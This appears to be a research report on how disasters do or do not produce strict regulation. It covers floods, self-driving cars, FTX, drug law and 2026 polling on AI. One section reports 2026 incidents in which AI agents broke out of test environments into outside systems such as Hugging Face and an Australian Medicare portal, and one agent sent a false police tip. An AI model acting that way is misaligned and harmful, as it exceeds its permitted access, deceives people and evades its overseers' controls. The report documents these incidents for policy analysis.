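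The best count of how often harm leads to new law comes from a study of Swiss floods. *Under which conditions do extreme events support a paradigm shift?* (Glaus, Gavilano and Ingold, 2024) lists every major flood in Switzerland between 1848 and 2020 and every change in flood law. Three of the 13 floods, or 23 percent, led to a fundamental change in policy, and these three did the most economic damage. The number of deaths made no clear difference, as floods that killed 27 people in 1910 and 16 in 2000 changed little. Only the 2005 flood drew much attention from newspapers or parliament. Heavy damage led to fundamental change only when an organised group of officials and experts already wanted a different policy.

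The 23 percent rate is not a reliable guide to other fields. Nobody can blame a company for a flood, and Glaus and colleagues counted only fundamental changes, a higher threshold than one step on the strictness scale. They also had to judge which flood caused which reform. The main law they connect to the 1868 flood came nine years later, and the shift they attribute partly to the 2005 flood had begun in the late 1990s.

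A much larger study, *Exposure to natural hazard events unassociated with policy change* (Nohrstedt, Mazzoleni and colleagues, 2021), found no effect. It compared disasters in 85 countries between 2007 and 2011 with changes in those countries' disaster policies up to 2015. Most countries reported progress, but those that had suffered more or worse disasters than usual did not report more of it, and if anything reported slightly less. However, governments graded themselves on a scale from 1 to 5, and a government that has just handled a disaster badly may give itself a lower grade.

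Smaller studies help explain the weak average. Rosbach's *Natural disasters must be unusual or deadly to prompt local climate policy* describes a study by Leanne Giordono and two colleagues of 15 episodes of extreme weather in American communities. Communities adopted new policies only after an event with many deaths or a presidential disaster declaration, and some still did nothing. Change also required concentrated media coverage in Democratic-leaning communities and recent experience of other unusual weather in Republican-leaning ones. Even then, the typical result was a levee or a tornado shelter.

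*Do natural hazard events and disasters trigger political and legislative change?* (Kirk, Ricart and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 99 papers on hazards that hit farming, forestry and fishing. It found limited evidence that these hazards led to new laws. Governments more often reviewed an existing policy or moved responsibility from one body to another.

A shock can also loosen the law. In a 2020 article covering 25 years of American gun legislation, Michael Luca, Deepak Malhotra and Christopher Poliquin found that state legislators introduced about 15 percent more gun bills in the year after a mass shooting in their state. But the only clear effect on enacted laws was in states with Republican-controlled legislatures, which passed more laws relaxing gun restrictions.

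Japan provides the strongest evidence for abrupt legal change. According to *Timescape of disaster risk governance in contemporary Japan*, the country's disaster law barely changed between 1965 and 1995, then changed in bursts after the Kobe earthquake of 1995 and the earthquake and tsunami of 2011. The second burst included more than fifteen laws in two months. Large shocks can therefore lead to many new laws, but the Japanese case provides little evidence about ordinary shocks.

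No study has counted focusing events and the resulting laws across industries, so the overall rate at which these events lead to laws is unknown. Most existing counts cover natural hazards, where there is no company to blame and none with an interest in blocking the law.

### Change without learning

A new law may also have little to do with the disaster that preceded it. Birkland's *Lessons of Disaster* (2006) distinguishes policy change from learning. Learning means that policymakers deliberately use new information revealed by a disaster to design better policy (Reiners, 2007, *Review of Lessons of Disaster*).

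Birkland's *Can Investigations of Disasters Go beyond Rhetoric to Yield Meaningful Lessons?* sorts official responses into five patterns. Officials may change policy before anyone has investigated, as Congress did with the Patriot Act after the attacks of 11 September 2001. They may publish a shallow report that protects them, or adopt changes that have little connection with what investigators recommend. A careful investigation may lead to nothing. In the fifth pattern, a careful investigation shapes policy, as when NASA changed its inspections after the loss of the space shuttle *Columbia* in 2003. Birkland calls the first three patterns "unfortunately quite common" but does not say how common each one is.

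### Self-driving cars

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber self-driving test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car's sensors had detected her more than five seconds before the crash, but its software repeatedly misclassified her, and Uber had disabled the carmaker's emergency braking system. Arizona's governor suspended Uber's tests eight days later.

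Before the crash, Congress was considering bills to loosen the rules on self-driving cars. In September 2017 the House passed a bill that would have exempted many thousands of the cars from existing safety standards and stopped states from setting their own rules on design. A Senate committee approved a similar bill. Some senators already thought it too weak, and after the crash its sponsors never got it to a vote in the full Senate. Herzberg's death may therefore have helped stop Congress from loosening the rules, an effect that wouldn't show up in a count of new laws.

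In June 2021, more than three years after Herzberg's death, the federal road safety regulator used its existing powers to order companies to report crashes involving automated driving. The order moved the industry from voluntary safety reports to compulsory disclosure (step 2).

In October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her in front of a robotaxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The robotaxi hit her, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 feet while trying to pull over. Three weeks later California's motor vehicle department suspended Cruise's permits, partly because, it said, the company had withheld video of the dragging. Cruise stopped operating nationwide, its chief executive resigned, and General Motors abandoned the robotaxi business in December 2024. None of this required a new national law, because California already had a permit system.

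National rules for autonomous vehicles were still unfinished in the summer of 2026. Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026) reported that the Trump administration was developing safety requirements for how they behave on the road. Later that month, Representative Kevin Mullin introduced a bill to keep robotaxis from obstructing emergency crews, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *New federal bill introduced by Bay Area lawmaker targets robotaxis* (2026). *Autonomous truck deployment prompts pushback as states write rules* (Chenoweth, 2026) describes states writing the rules for driverless trucks amid public wariness and lawsuits.

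Unlike Massengill, self-driving car companies can also argue that delaying their product is itself dangerous, because human drivers and ordinary cars were involved in more than 36,000 American deaths in 2018.

### FTX

FTX, one of the largest cryptocurrency exchanges, went bankrupt on 11 November 2022, nine days after a news site raised doubts about its finances. It had secretly lent customers' deposits to a trading firm owned by its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, and about $8 billion was missing. A jury convicted him of fraud a year later, and a judge sentenced him to 25 years in prison.

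The collapse of FTX seemed to meet every condition in Kingdon's theory. It was sudden and had more than a million potential victims, and two senators had already proposed a bill in August 2022 to put exchanges like FTX under the federal commodities regulator. But Bankman-Fried had been the bill's most prominent supporter in the industry, and after his arrest few politicians wanted to pass a law he had lobbied for. Some defenders of the industry also argued that he had committed an old-fashioned fraud, which was already illegal, so the case revealed no gap in the law. Regulators sued other exchanges in 2023 under existing securities law.

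The GENIUS Act, the first major American crypto law, passed in July 2025, 32 months after the bankruptcy. It covers stablecoins, which are digital tokens meant to keep a fixed value, usually one dollar. Issuers need official approval, must hold a dollar of safe assets for every dollar of tokens, and must publish details of those assets every month. These requirements put issuers at step 5, so the Act counts as a tightening.

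The Act is poor evidence that FTX's collapse led to a new law. FTX failed because it misused deposits, and the Act sets no general rules for how exchanges handle deposits. Crypto companies wanted the law because official approval would make their tokens more respectable. A political fund they financed had spent over $130 million on the 2024 elections. Regulators were also retreating by then, and in February 2025 they dropped their main case against Coinbase, the largest American exchange.

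The European Union adopted much broader crypto rules in May 2023, six months after FTX went bankrupt. Negotiators had already agreed on the main terms in June 2022, when FTX still looked healthy, so anyone working backwards from the law could easily mistake the bankruptcy for its cause.

### Jesse Gelsinger

Jesse Gelsinger, an 18-year-old from Arizona, had a rare liver disorder that he controlled with medication and a strict diet. In September 1999 he volunteered for a gene therapy trial at the University of Pennsylvania, knowing that it would not cure him. Doctors injected him with a virus carrying a working copy of the gene he needed. He had a severe immune reaction and died four days later.

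The FDA found that the researchers had not properly reported serious side effects in earlier patients. The consent form left out the deaths of monkeys given similar treatment. The director of the university's gene therapy institute held shares in a company that stood to gain from the research. When the National Institutes of Health (NIH) asked other laboratories for their records on the same type of virus, it learned of 691 serious incidents. NIH rules required researchers to report these promptly, but they had done so for only 39.

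A Senate subcommittee heard testimony from Gelsinger's father in February 2000, but Congress passed no law. It had little need to, because the drug law of 1962 had already put trials under FDA control. The FDA had stopped the institute's trials in January. That spring the FDA and the NIH required closer monitoring of gene therapy trials generally, and in June the government set up a new office to protect research participants.

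The young man's death led to no statute, even though the public knew who he was, investigators had found people to blame, and the story was national news. It did lead to other changes, which a study that counted only statutes would leave out.

### What separates the successes from the failures

Five conditions come up repeatedly in accounts of successful reform. The evidence for them is uneven.

| Condition | A case that fits | A case that does not | Tested or inferred |
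| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Visible victims | The elixir, 1937 | Gelsinger, 1999 | Researchers have tested severity, with mixed results, but not visibility |
| A culprit | *Exxon Valdez*, 1989 | FTX, 2022 | Inferred |
| A ready bill | Thalidomide, 1962 | FTX, 2022 | Partly tested: the Swiss study found that organised support for change mattered |
| A willing venue | California's privacy law, 2018 | California's design code, which a judge blocked | Partly tested: the effect of shootings and storms varied with local politics |
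| Divided industry opposition | The 1906 food and drug law | The Kids Online Safety Act | Inferred |

A clear culprit may do less to bring about new law than the usual accounts suggest, because a culprit can make the public angry without giving legislators a flaw in the law to fix. After Herzberg's death, Arizona prosecutors declined to charge Uber and charged the safety driver instead. Bankman-Fried's conviction satisfied people who wanted someone punished. In 1937, FDA officials gave legislators something to fix by blaming the law as well as Massengill.

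Legislators also seem to have less reason to act when an agency can already stop the dangerous activity, though this condition too is only inferred from the failures. California had a permit system for robotaxis, the FDA could halt trials, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission could withhold licences after Three Mile Island. Officials under a strict regime can therefore respond to accidents without moving the industry up a step on the strictness scale, which may make the regime look unresponsive.

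These five conditions do not work as a checklist. They have 32 possible yes-or-no combinations, far more than the number of well-documented disasters, and writers usually decide whether a venue was "willing" after they know whether it acted. A fair test would score each condition in the first week after an accident and check the outcome years later.

### What happens to strict laws afterwards

People notice the drawbacks of strict rules more as the disaster recedes. In 1973 the economist Sam Peltzman tried to measure those drawbacks for the 1962 drug law. Companies introduced about 40 genuinely new drugs a year in the decade before the law and about 16 a year afterwards. Peltzman used data from before 1962 to predict how many new drugs would have appeared without the law, and attributed the whole shortfall to the law.

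He then compared that loss with the benefit of keeping useless drugs off the market. If doctors had often been fooled into prescribing useless drugs before 1962, sales of new drugs should have dropped as doctors learned that the drugs didn't work. He found little sign of this, so he estimated that the benefit was close to zero. He concluded that the law cost patients as much as a 5 to 10 percent tax on their medicines would have.

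Critics objected that the number of new drugs had started to decline before 1962, and that many of the missing ones would have been minor variations on existing products. Sales are also a poor measure of whether a drug works, because a patient who recovers can't easily tell whether the drug was responsible. The FDA's later review of older products suggests that doctors had been fooled fairly often.

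In 1978, Henry Grabowski, John Vernon and Lacy Glenn Thomas made a better comparison, between the United States and Britain, where controls were lighter. Between the early and late 1960s, the number of new drugs per dollar of research fell about sixfold in the United States and about threefold in Britain. Much of the American decline was therefore not due to the American law, but the law probably did make new drugs substantially more expensive to develop.

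Congress never repealed the efficacy rule, but pressure from companies and from people with AIDS, who were dying while drugs awaited approval, changed how the FDA applied it. Under a 1992 law, companies pay fees that let the FDA hire more reviewers, and the FDA commits to deadlines. Congress's audit office found that the median approval time for standard new drugs fell from about 27 months in 1993 to 14 in 2001. Faster review may have reduced safety. In 2008 Carpenter and two colleagues reported that drugs approved just before a deadline were more likely to have safety problems later, although the FDA disputed some of their data. In 2004 Merck withdrew the painkiller Vioxx because it raised the risk of heart attacks, and three years later Congress responded by giving the FDA more power over drugs already on sale.

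Safety rules for American railroads have outlasted most of the price controls. By the 1970s price controls kept railroads from matching the rates of trucks or dropping lines that lost money, and several large companies went bankrupt. The Staggers Act of 1980 let railroads set most of their own rates, which fell by more than 40 percent after inflation over the following decades. In 1995 Congress abolished the commission it had created in 1887 to regulate railroads. But trains still must have the automatic couplers and power brakes that Congress first required in 1893.

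The United States has loosened nuclear licensing, but companies still need a licence. The ADVANCE Act of July 2024, which only two senators voted against, cut fees for companies developing new reactor designs and told the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to revise its mission so that regulation would not unnecessarily limit nuclear power. In May 2025 President Trump ordered the NRC to decide on new reactors within 18 months, reconsider its radiation limits and rewrite its rules by November 2026. The NRC has also been told to consider the benefits of nuclear power, which partly revives the double duty of promoting and regulating it that Congress took away from the Atomic Energy Commission. Outright bans have been less durable than licensing. Wisconsin, Kentucky, Montana and West Virginia all repealed restrictions on new plants between 2016 and 2022.

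In all three industries, safety rules stayed at the same level on the strictness scale, while officials made them quicker or cheaper to comply with. This is a small sample, and these industries are well known partly because their laws survived.

Measures that rest on an agency's decision are easier to undo. Birkland's *Lessons of Disaster* describes Project Impact, a federal programme begun in 1997 to help towns prepare for disasters. Supporters credited it with limiting the damage in Seattle when an earthquake struck in 2001. The Bush administration ended it that year, and Birkland thinks this was fairly easy because Congress had never required the programme. In the cases above, the NIH likewise stopped its separate review of gene therapy trials in 2019, and the road safety regulator relaxed its crash-reporting order in 2025.

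Years without a crisis can weaken support for rules. Aizenman's *Financial Crisis and the Paradox of Under and Overregulation* models voters who do not know how likely a crisis is and revise their estimate each year. Suppose they think the annual risk is equally likely to be 20 percent or 2 percent, an average of 11 percent. After ten years without a crisis, their estimate falls to about 4 percent, and they support less regulation. But good regulation also prevents crises, so voters who do not allow for this will think a rule that works is unnecessary.

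### Should crisis laws expire?

The law professors Roberta Romano and John Coffee draw opposite lessons from this cycle, using examples mainly from finance. In June 2002, six months after the energy company Enron went bankrupt, the telephone company WorldCom admitted to an accounting fraud of several billion dollars. Congress passed the Sarbanes–Oxley Act almost unanimously within five weeks.

Romano argued in 2005 that the Act was badly made. Its supporters had attached existing ideas to the scandal, and few legislators dared to oppose them. She reviewed research on several provisions, including a ban on auditors selling most consulting services to the companies they audit, and found that most of it gave little reason to expect the provisions to work. The Securities and Exchange Commission expected the required yearly report on financial controls to cost about $91,000 per company, but early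 surveys of large companies put the full cost of reporting and auditing in the millions. Romano proposed that laws passed in a crisis should expire after several years unless Congress renews them with better evidence.

Coffee replied in 2012 that this would let the industry win. He argued that investors are numerous and scattered, and each has too little at stake to lobby, while banks and large companies lobby all the time. Only a crisis makes the public angry enough to overcome that advantage. Once the crisis passes, the industry resumes lobbying regulators and Congress, and enforcement weakens until the next crash. Coffee called this cycle the "regulatory sine curve". He thought a flawed law passed in a crisis was usually better than none, because Congress would not pass a better one in calm times.

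Later events fit Coffee's description of erosion. Congress exempted small companies from Sarbanes–Oxley's audit of financial controls in 2010, and in 2012 it gave many newly listed companies up to five years' relief from the same requirement. In 2018 it raised the asset threshold at which banks automatically face the strictest Dodd–Frank rules from $50 billion to $250 billion. Silicon Valley Bank, which had about $209 billion in assets, failed in March 2023. But erosion does not prove that the original rules were good. A 2014 review by John Coates and Suraj Srinivasan found that the evidence was still insufficient to tell whether the benefits of Sarbanes–Oxley exceeded its costs.

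The medicines cases don't fit either professor's account neatly. Officials devised the 1938 safety review requirement in the months after the elixir deaths, which is the kind of haste Romano distrusts, yet the requirement has lasted more than eighty years. Congress took the efficacy rule from a bill about something else, as her theory predicts, but by then Kefauver had been holding hearings on the industry for more than two years.

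Laws with expiry dates offer some evidence on Romano's proposal. Congress let the 1994 federal ban on many semi-automatic rifles expire in 2004, although polls showed that most Americans supported it. It renewed most of the Patriot Act's temporary surveillance powers in 2006, when the agencies that used them were lobbying to keep them. Every five years since 1992, it has also renewed the fees that drug companies pay for FDA reviews, because the companies want quick decisions and the FDA depends on the money.

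## Public trust in AI and the incidents of 2026

In the earlier cases, strict laws usually followed a disaster that people could picture. A loss of trust, like Facebook's after 2018, could also lead to strict laws, but more slowly and less reliably. During 2026, AI agents (models that carry out long tasks on their own) repeatedly broke into other organisations' computer systems. Americans already disliked AI by then. Most of the good polling on trust predates the break-ins, so it is better evidence of how people felt beforehand than of how the break-ins affected trust.

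### The same questions over time

In 2021, 37 percent of Americans told the Pew Research Center that they were more concerned than excited about the increased use of AI in daily life. The figure reached 52 percent in 2023, when ChatGPT was new, and has barely changed since, according to Pew's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026).

That question measures fear. Pew asked about trust in 2024 and again in February 2026, when it surveyed 5,119 adults for *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026). Gallup and Bentley University have asked every year since 2023 how much people trust businesses to use AI responsibly. *Americans Cool Toward AI* (Gallup, 2026) reports the latest result, from a survey of 3,270 adults in May. The best repeated question on regulation is from Navigator Research, a progressive polling project, in *More Anxious than Hopeful,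 Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

| Answer | Source | Earlier | Latest, 2026 | Democrats | Republicans |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Little or no confidence in US companies to develop and use AI responsibly | Gottfried and colleagues | 59% (2024) | 59% (February) | 59% → 65% | 60% → 53% |
| Little or no confidence in the US government to regulate AI effectively | Gottfried and colleagues | 62% (2024) | 67% (February) | 54% → 74% | 70% → 61% |
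| Trust businesses "a lot" or "some" to use AI responsibly | Gallup | 31% (2025) | 27% (May) | – | 41% → 35% |
| More concerned than excited about AI in daily life | Pew Research Center | 50% (2025) | 52% (June) | 56% | 49% |
| Want more regulation of AI | Navigator Research | 60% (December 2025) | 66% (October) | 74% | 61% |

Confidence in the companies was equally low in 2024 and 2026. Democrats lost confidence in the government while Republicans gained some, which the overall figure doesn't show. The presidency changed hands between the two surveys, so many people were probably judging the administration rather than AI policy.

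The clearest change is among young adults. In Gallup's survey, the share of people under 30 with at least some trust in businesses fell from 30 to 20 percent in a year. In Pew's, the share who were mainly concerned about AI rose from 31 percent in 2021 to 55 percent in 2026. Unfamiliarity can't explain this, since most people under 30 use chatbots.

About two-thirds of Americans doubt that the government can regulate AI, and about two-thirds want more regulation. *Ahead of the Midterms, Most Americans Want More Regulation of AI* (Agsten and Bruine de Bruin, 2026) reports the same combination in a University of Southern California survey of 2,980 people in October. Seventy-six percent thought the government was doing too little to regulate AI, including 86 percent of Democrats and 68 percent of Republicans. On data centres, 71 percent did not trust big technology companies at all to act in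 society's interest, and 59 percent had no trust in the national government.

Aghion and colleagues found a similar pattern across countries. Americans would apparently prefer someone outside government to regulate AI. When Navigator asked people to pick the three bodies they would most trust to do it, 48 percent picked independent experts from outside government and industry, 33 percent picked a new federal agency like the FDA, and 21 percent picked AI companies.

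### Why the polls disagree

Poll results on how Americans view the pace of AI vary widely. The table shows Pew's results alongside five national polls collected in *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast* (Hendrix, 2026).

| Poll, 2026 | Sample | What it asked | Too fast, or slow down | Democrats | Republicans |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fox News, 23–26 January | 1,005 registered voters | Whether "the use of artificial intelligence is moving too quickly" | 59% | 64% | 54% |
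| Pew, 17–23 February | 5,119 adults | Whether AI is advancing too quickly, with "not sure" as an option | 63% | – | – |
| CBS News/YouGov, 16–18 September | 2,051 adults | What companies should do about "the speed of A.I. research and development" | 55% | 68% | 41% |
| Quinnipiac, 24–27 September | 1,202 adults | Whether companies should stop or slow down "until their safety can be evaluated" | 77% | – | – |
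| AP-NORC, 24–28 September | 2,140 adults | Whether AI in the US "is developing too fast" | 64% | 76% | 54% |
| Economist/YouGov, 2–5 October | 1,381 registered voters | Whether AI "is advancing too quickly or too slowly" | 71% | 82% | 59% |

CBS and Quinnipiac asked about slowing down AI within about a week of each other, and their results differ by 22 points. Quinnipiac tied the slowdown to checking that the systems were safe, which few people would oppose, while CBS gave no reason. Some Republicans also seem to think that AI is moving too fast without wanting companies to slow down. More than half of Republicans chose "too fast" or "too quickly" in the other polls, but only 41 percent told CBS that companies should slow down or stop.

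The answers a survey offers also affect its results. In Pew's survey, 63 percent of the whole sample said "too quickly" and 16 percent said they were not sure. Excluding those who were not sure raises the "too quickly" share to 75 percent. Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, points out that many people choose a middle answer when one is offered. When Quinnipiac asked in March whether AI would do more harm or more good, 55 percent said harm and 34 percent said good. Gallup also offered "equal amounts", which 52 percent chose, while 39 percent said harm and 9 percent said good. The two questions were not identical, but the middle answer seems to attract mild optimists more than pessimists.

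Pollsters also find their respondents in different ways. YouGov, which ran two of these polls, uses an opt-in panel that anyone can join. Roser leaves out opt-in polls because they can be badly wrong. In one, 20 percent of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust was a myth, compared with 3 percent on Pew's randomly recruited panel.

In every poll, far more people wanted AI to slow down than to speed up. But the 12-point rise between the Fox figure from January and the *Economist* figure from October may come entirely from differences in the wording and the panel.

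### Europe, Asia and Latin America

Americans are unusually gloomy about AI. Gallup found that more adults had positive feelings about AI than negative ones in 34 of the 37 countries where it asked (Chalfant, 2026, *Adults worldwide feel more positive on AI, poll finds*). People in rich countries with many daily AI users tended to be more afraid of what AI would do, a pattern Gallup called the "Paradox of the Worried West" (Gault, 2026, *Americans Fear AI Will Make the World Worse, Love It Anyway*).

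*Global Attitudes on AI 2026*, an Ipsos survey of 32 countries, found a similar divide, with more excitement in Asia and Latin America and more nervousness in Europe and North America. In a 25-country Pew survey from 2025, about half of adults in Italy and the United States were more concerned than excited, compared with 16 percent in South Korea. Trust in government to regulate AI well varied even more, at 89 percent in India and 22 percent in Greece.

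### Break-ins by AI agents

In July 2026, two OpenAI agents attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. The attack took place between 9 and 13 July, according to the Washington Examiner's *Hugging Face says OpenAI agent was in system days before attack*. Hugging Face announced the attack on 16 July and said it had gone to the police, but it did not know whose agent was responsible. Five days later, OpenAI identified its own models as the attackers, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. According to a Reuters report summarised by Paganini (2026), OpenAI did not notice the attack until well after Hugging Face had contained it and the FBI had heard about it.

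A month later OpenAI published its own investigation, described in Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). OpenAI reported that the agents had also got into other companies' systems, including those of a customer of the cloud provider Modal Labs. On 27 June a monitoring tool had alerted staff to suspicious activity, and they had decided the test did not need to stop. A month before that, an OpenAI team had seen agents going online when they were not allowed to.

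The Australian case happened earlier but became public later. In June, an OpenAI agent entered the Medicare Statistics Portal, which holds data on Australia's public health insurance, and opened public and non-public files, according to *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026). OpenAI took months to tell the government, which Prime Minister Anthony Albanese called "way too long" (Kobie, 2026, *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’ for OpenAI*). Albanese described the breach to the United Nations in late September. The agent might also have compromised three other government systems, according to *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”* (Hollingworth, 2026). Officials may have been slow too, since *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, 2026) describes emails and texts that reveal delays in Canberra.

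Other companies had similar cases, mostly during security tests in which the models were supposed to attack only simulated targets. The table's last column gives the main reason each case does not qualify as a focusing event.

| Incident | Who was affected | Who told the public, and when | Main weakness as a focusing event |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hugging Face, July | Hugging Face and users of at least two other services | Hugging Face, 16 July; OpenAI, 21 July | No known harm to the public |
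| Medicare portal, June | An Australian government data service | The prime minister, late September | Officials knew before the public, and the breach was three months old |
| Four Anthropic test intrusions | Outside organisations whose systems Claude entered | Anthropic, 30 July to 9 September | The news came out piece by piece over six weeks |
| Meta and Google test intrusions | One company in Meta's case and three in Google's | Both companies confirmed them, August and September | They resembled cases already in the news |
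| False police tip, July | Philadelphia police | Anthropic, 9 October | Almost no harm |

In the last case, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a made-up tip to a police website about unsolved murders. The tip was marked as spam. The police called the delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable", according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026).

### Near misses without victims

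The Hugging Face attack comes closest to Birkland's definition of a focusing event. It was sudden, it had no close precedent, and most officials heard about it at the same time as the public. It also suggested that a more capable agent could do far more damage.

Each later case was less surprising. By mid-October OpenAI alone had published 19 examples of its agents misbehaving, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026). Regular disclosure helps researchers, but it also gets the public used to such events.

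None of the cases visibly hurt a large number of people. The victims were organisations, which lost security and staff time. Albanese called the direct effects of the Medicare breach minor, according to Information Age. Hugging Face's chief executive said "we strongly believe there was no malicious intent" on OpenAI's part. In 1937 officials could show newspapers a photograph of a dead six-year-old. The agent incidents offer nothing comparable, and a legislator who used one to argue for a bill would first have to explain what an agent is.

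The incidents have what researchers call signal value, because they are evidence of how competent the companies are. Staff who see an alarm and let the test continue raise much the same worry as the operators who misread their reactor at Three Mile Island.

### Has trust collapsed?

AI companies never had much public trust to lose, and surveys that repeat the same questions about them show no drop as large or as fast as the one among Facebook users after Cambridge Analytica. Pew's figure did not change between 2024 and 2026. Gallup's fell by four points but was still higher than in 2023 and 2024.

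Confidence in the government as overseer fell by 20 points among Democrats but rose by nine among Republicans, so the net change is small.

The public's steady dislike of AI has hardened, at least up to the summer. All the trust surveys in the first table took place before 16 July, so they cannot show how the incidents affected trust. Quinnipiac later found that 74 percent of Americans distrust the leaders of AI companies, but that is a single poll. Trust may have collapsed since July, and the next Pew and Gallup surveys should show whether it did.

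Navigator's polling is the closest thing to a before-and-after comparison. In December 2025, 7 percent of Americans put AI among the five issues that the president and Congress should focus on. That share rose to 11 percent in August 2026, 16 percent in September and 21 percent in early October. Support for more regulation rose six points over the whole period. Other polling also shows growing concern. *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reports a YouGov poll from 18–21 September in which 53 percent of Democrats but only 29 percent of Republicans called the risks of AI very serious.

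The incidents probably contributed, but a lot else happened in those weeks. In the midterm campaign, Democrats were attacking the administration's resistance to regulation. In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for companies to moderate the pace of development, and President Trump rejected the idea. The largest monthly rises also came well after the Hugging Face attack, which suggests that a single break-in had little effect on public opinion.

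### Jobs, children and the companies' own warnings

Most people have stronger reasons to dislike AI than agents breaking into computer systems, and many expect it to reduce the number of jobs. In Pew Research Center's June survey, 71 percent expected AI to lead to fewer jobs in the country over the next twenty years, up from 64 percent in 2024. In Gallup's polling, the share expecting fewer jobs over the next ten years rose from 73 to 79 percent. Any such losses will probably come gradually and in many places at once, so Congress is unlikely to have a single dramatic event to respond to.

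Harm to children does produce named victims and a company to blame, as it did in the families' lawsuits against Meta. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who had killed himself, sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged him. OpenAI denied responsibility. Parents have brought similar cases against other chatbot companies, but the cases arrive one at a time. They also concern how chatbots talk to teenagers, so they seem more likely to lead to rules on chatbots for minors than to controls on the release of frontier models.

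Data centres, the warehouses of computers that run AI, cause more local anger than the models do. People worry about electricity bills and water. A September poll described in PBS News' *The one issue where Republicans and Democrats are unified before the midterms* (2026) found that concern about AI's effects on the environment had grown over the year. Mills's *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown* (2026) reports that some focus group participants called the buildings "soulless" and wondered whether they were for surveillance.

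AI executives have also frightened people by warning in public about mass unemployment and worse, whereas British ministers insisted that beef was safe and railway directors insisted that they could be trusted with the brakes. The law professor Nathaniel Persily told a Newsweek event that the AI warnings had reinforced existing anxieties, which built on years of distrust of social media companies. In a September Quinnipiac poll, 73 percent of Americans said they were very or somewhat concerned that AI could threaten human survival. Some leaders of AI companies had helped to spread that idea.

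### The midterm elections

Democrats won control of Congress on 3 November 2026. Chow (2026), in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, writes that opposition to data centres helped shape key races and that political funds backed by the AI industry struggled to turn their spending into victories. Democrats who took a hard line on data centres won the governorships of Texas, Ohio and Georgia from Republicans, according to PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026). Opponents of development also won 40 of 41 local ballot measures, as voters approved 27 that restricted or criticised data centres and rejected 13 that would have helped developers.

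Whether the issue decided many votes depends on how pollsters asked:

- Cygnal, a Republican polling firm, found after the election that AI came last among the issues driving people's votes, at 1 percent.
- In an NBC News poll from October, 3 percent named AI data centres as the most important issue facing the country, according to Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026).
- In exit polls, more than half of voters called data centres a major factor in their vote, according to CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026).

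These results are compatible, because someone who can name only one issue will usually name the cost of living but can still call data centres a major factor when asked about them separately. In Navigator's October poll, where people could pick five issues, 61 percent chose inflation and 21 percent chose AI.

The exit polls probably exaggerate how much the issue of data centres helped Democrats. Most Republican voters also opposed a data centre in their area but still voted Republican. Reason, a libertarian magazine that favours data centres, notes that Democrats who featured data centres in their advertising tended to do worse than those who did not. It suggests that candidates of both parties had turned against data centres, so Democrats had less of an advantage on the issue.

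A vote against a data centre is also weak evidence about frontier AI. Voters' main concern was the price of electricity, and refusing planning permission does not affect when a company releases a model. Andrew Mamo, a Democratic communications adviser, told the Newsweek event that voters were angry at a world "spinning faster and less and less in their control", not at any one thing AI had done.

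Still, when Cygnal asked voters which industries Democrats should crack down on, they put AI companies and data centres alongside health insurers and drug companies. Most voters therefore agree with a politician who supports strict rules on AI, but few are likely to change their vote over it. The Kids Online Safety Act had similar support but had not become law more than four years after senators introduced it.

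## How the law on frontier AI has changed since 2022

Most of the law governing frontier AI in December 2026 predated that summer's break-ins. When OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, American developers were subject only to general law, which is step 0 on the strictness scale. Over the next four years, federal law rose to step 2 and then fell back to step 1, while Illinois, the European Union and China adopted considerably stricter laws.

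### Promises, a reporting rule and its repeal

ChatGPT showed politicians and the public at the same time what language models could do, though it caused no disaster. In May 2023 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, suggested to a Senate subcommittee that Congress create an agency to license the most capable models, but Congress did not take up the idea. In July seven companies, including OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic, promised President Biden they would test their models before release and share what they learned about the risks (step 1).

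Biden added a compulsory rule by executive order in October 2023. The order used the Defense Production Act, a law from the Korean War, to make companies tell the government when they trained a model with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations and hand over the results of their safety tests. No model known at the time had reached that threshold. The rule put frontier developers at step 2.

The rule rested on an executive order, so a later president could cancel it with a signature. The 2024 Republican platform promised to repeal the order, and Trump did so on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. Republicans had always considered the order a burden on the industry, and winning the election allowed them to repeal it, although nothing had happened in the meantime to make AI look safer.

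### The states go further

California's legislature passed a much stronger bill, SB 1047, in August 2024. It covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. Developers would have had to write a safety plan, be able to shut a model down completely and, from 2026, pay for a yearly independent audit (step 4). The state could also have sued them over serious harm. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill. Anthropic asked for amendments, got many of them, and wrote that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September, arguing that it would give the public false confidence because smaller models might be just as dangerous.

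Newsom asked a group of academics for advice, and in June 2025 they recommended disclosure, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers. Scott Wiener, who had sponsored the vetoed bill, wrote a new one, SB 53, along those lines. Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after his veto. The law omits the compulsory audit in the vetoed bill. It requires companies to report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if somebody's life is in immediate danger, and sets a penalty of up to $1 million for a violation.

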